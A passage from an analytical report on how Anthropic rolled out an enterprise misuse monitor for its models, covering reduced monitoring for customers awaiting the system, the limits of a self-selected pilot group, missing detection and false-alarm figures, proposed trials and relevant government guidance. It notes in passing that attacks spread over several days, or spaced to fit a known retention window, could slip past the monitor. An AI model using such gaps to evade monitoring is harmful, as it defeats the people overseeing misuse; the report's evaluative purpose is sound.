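Customers waiting for the new system had less monitoring than the June rule required. Anthropic's *Covered Models* describes an arrangement that lets eligible organisations use the Fable models with zero retention until that system is ready for them. Classifiers still check each request as it arrives, and Anthropic can withdraw the arrangement if it sees misuse, but an attack spread over several days would be harder to notice. A customer that used the arrangement from the announcement to the beta had this reduced monitoring for 83 days.

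### What 100 chosen customers can show

Help Net Security's *Anthropic's Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* (2026) points out that the 100 customers were "a self-selected group of large buyers", not a survey of the market. How much this matters depends on the question. To identify contractual and legal obstacles, Anthropic was right to ask banks and law firms, since a random sample might have included few of them.

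The group is much less suitable for predicting how well the system will protect others, because alerts now go to the customer, who needs staff to review them. A large bank probably has a security team on duty all night, while a firm with 20 employees may not read a weekend alert until Monday. Selection also continued after the design phase, since customers had to apply and Anthropic's *Enterprise Frontier Safeguards* warned that completing the form didn't guarantee access.

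Anthropic's announcements don't include detection or false alarm rates. The company could have gathered better evidence from the same phased rollout by choosing at random which eligible applicants got the monitor first. But it would also have needed a way to count attacks on those still waiting, because most would go unnoticed without the monitor. With the customers' agreement, testers could have carried out the same simulated credential theft at organisations in both groups and recorded how long each took to notice.

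False alarms are also hard to count because Anthropic can't see the conversation behind an alert and learns whether the alert was right only if the customer reports back. This design satisfied the customers' privacy rules, but it makes the safeguard harder to evaluate. A short form attached to each alert could recover some of the missing information.

A trial could also help show how much data the monitor needs. Help Net Security notes that Anthropic doesn't argue for 30 days specifically, or say how long a period its automated systems analyse at a time. Customers who already store 30 days of data could let the software analyse 7, 14 and 30 days of the same traffic in shadow mode. If 7 days were enough to reveal nearly all the confirmed attacks, there would be a good case for keeping less data, although attackers who knew the limit could space out their requests.

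### What official guidance requires

In October 2024, three months after the CrowdStrike outage, the US agencies CISA and the FBI and the Australian Cyber Security Centre published *Safe Software Deployment*, a voluntary guide for software manufacturers. The guide recommends that a company plan and test a release, use it internally, give it to a canary group and then to more users in controlled steps, and use lessons from each release to plan the next. The advice also fits a new classifier, since a classifier is software.

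The safety and security chapter of the EU's 2025 code of practice for general-purpose AI lists staged access to a model as an example of a safety mitigation. The developer might first admit only vetted users, then let in more as it monitors the results. The staging is itself the safeguard, and it applies to the model. The code also calls for safeguards that withstand attempts to get around them, which a developer can test by red-teaming without a partial rollout.

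Article 9 of the EU AI Act comes closer to a binding duty. Providers of high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants, will have to test them before sale against metrics and thresholds set in advance, partly to identify suitable ways of reducing risk. Testing under real-world conditions is optional. None of these three texts requires a developer to try a new safeguard on some users before giving it to the rest.
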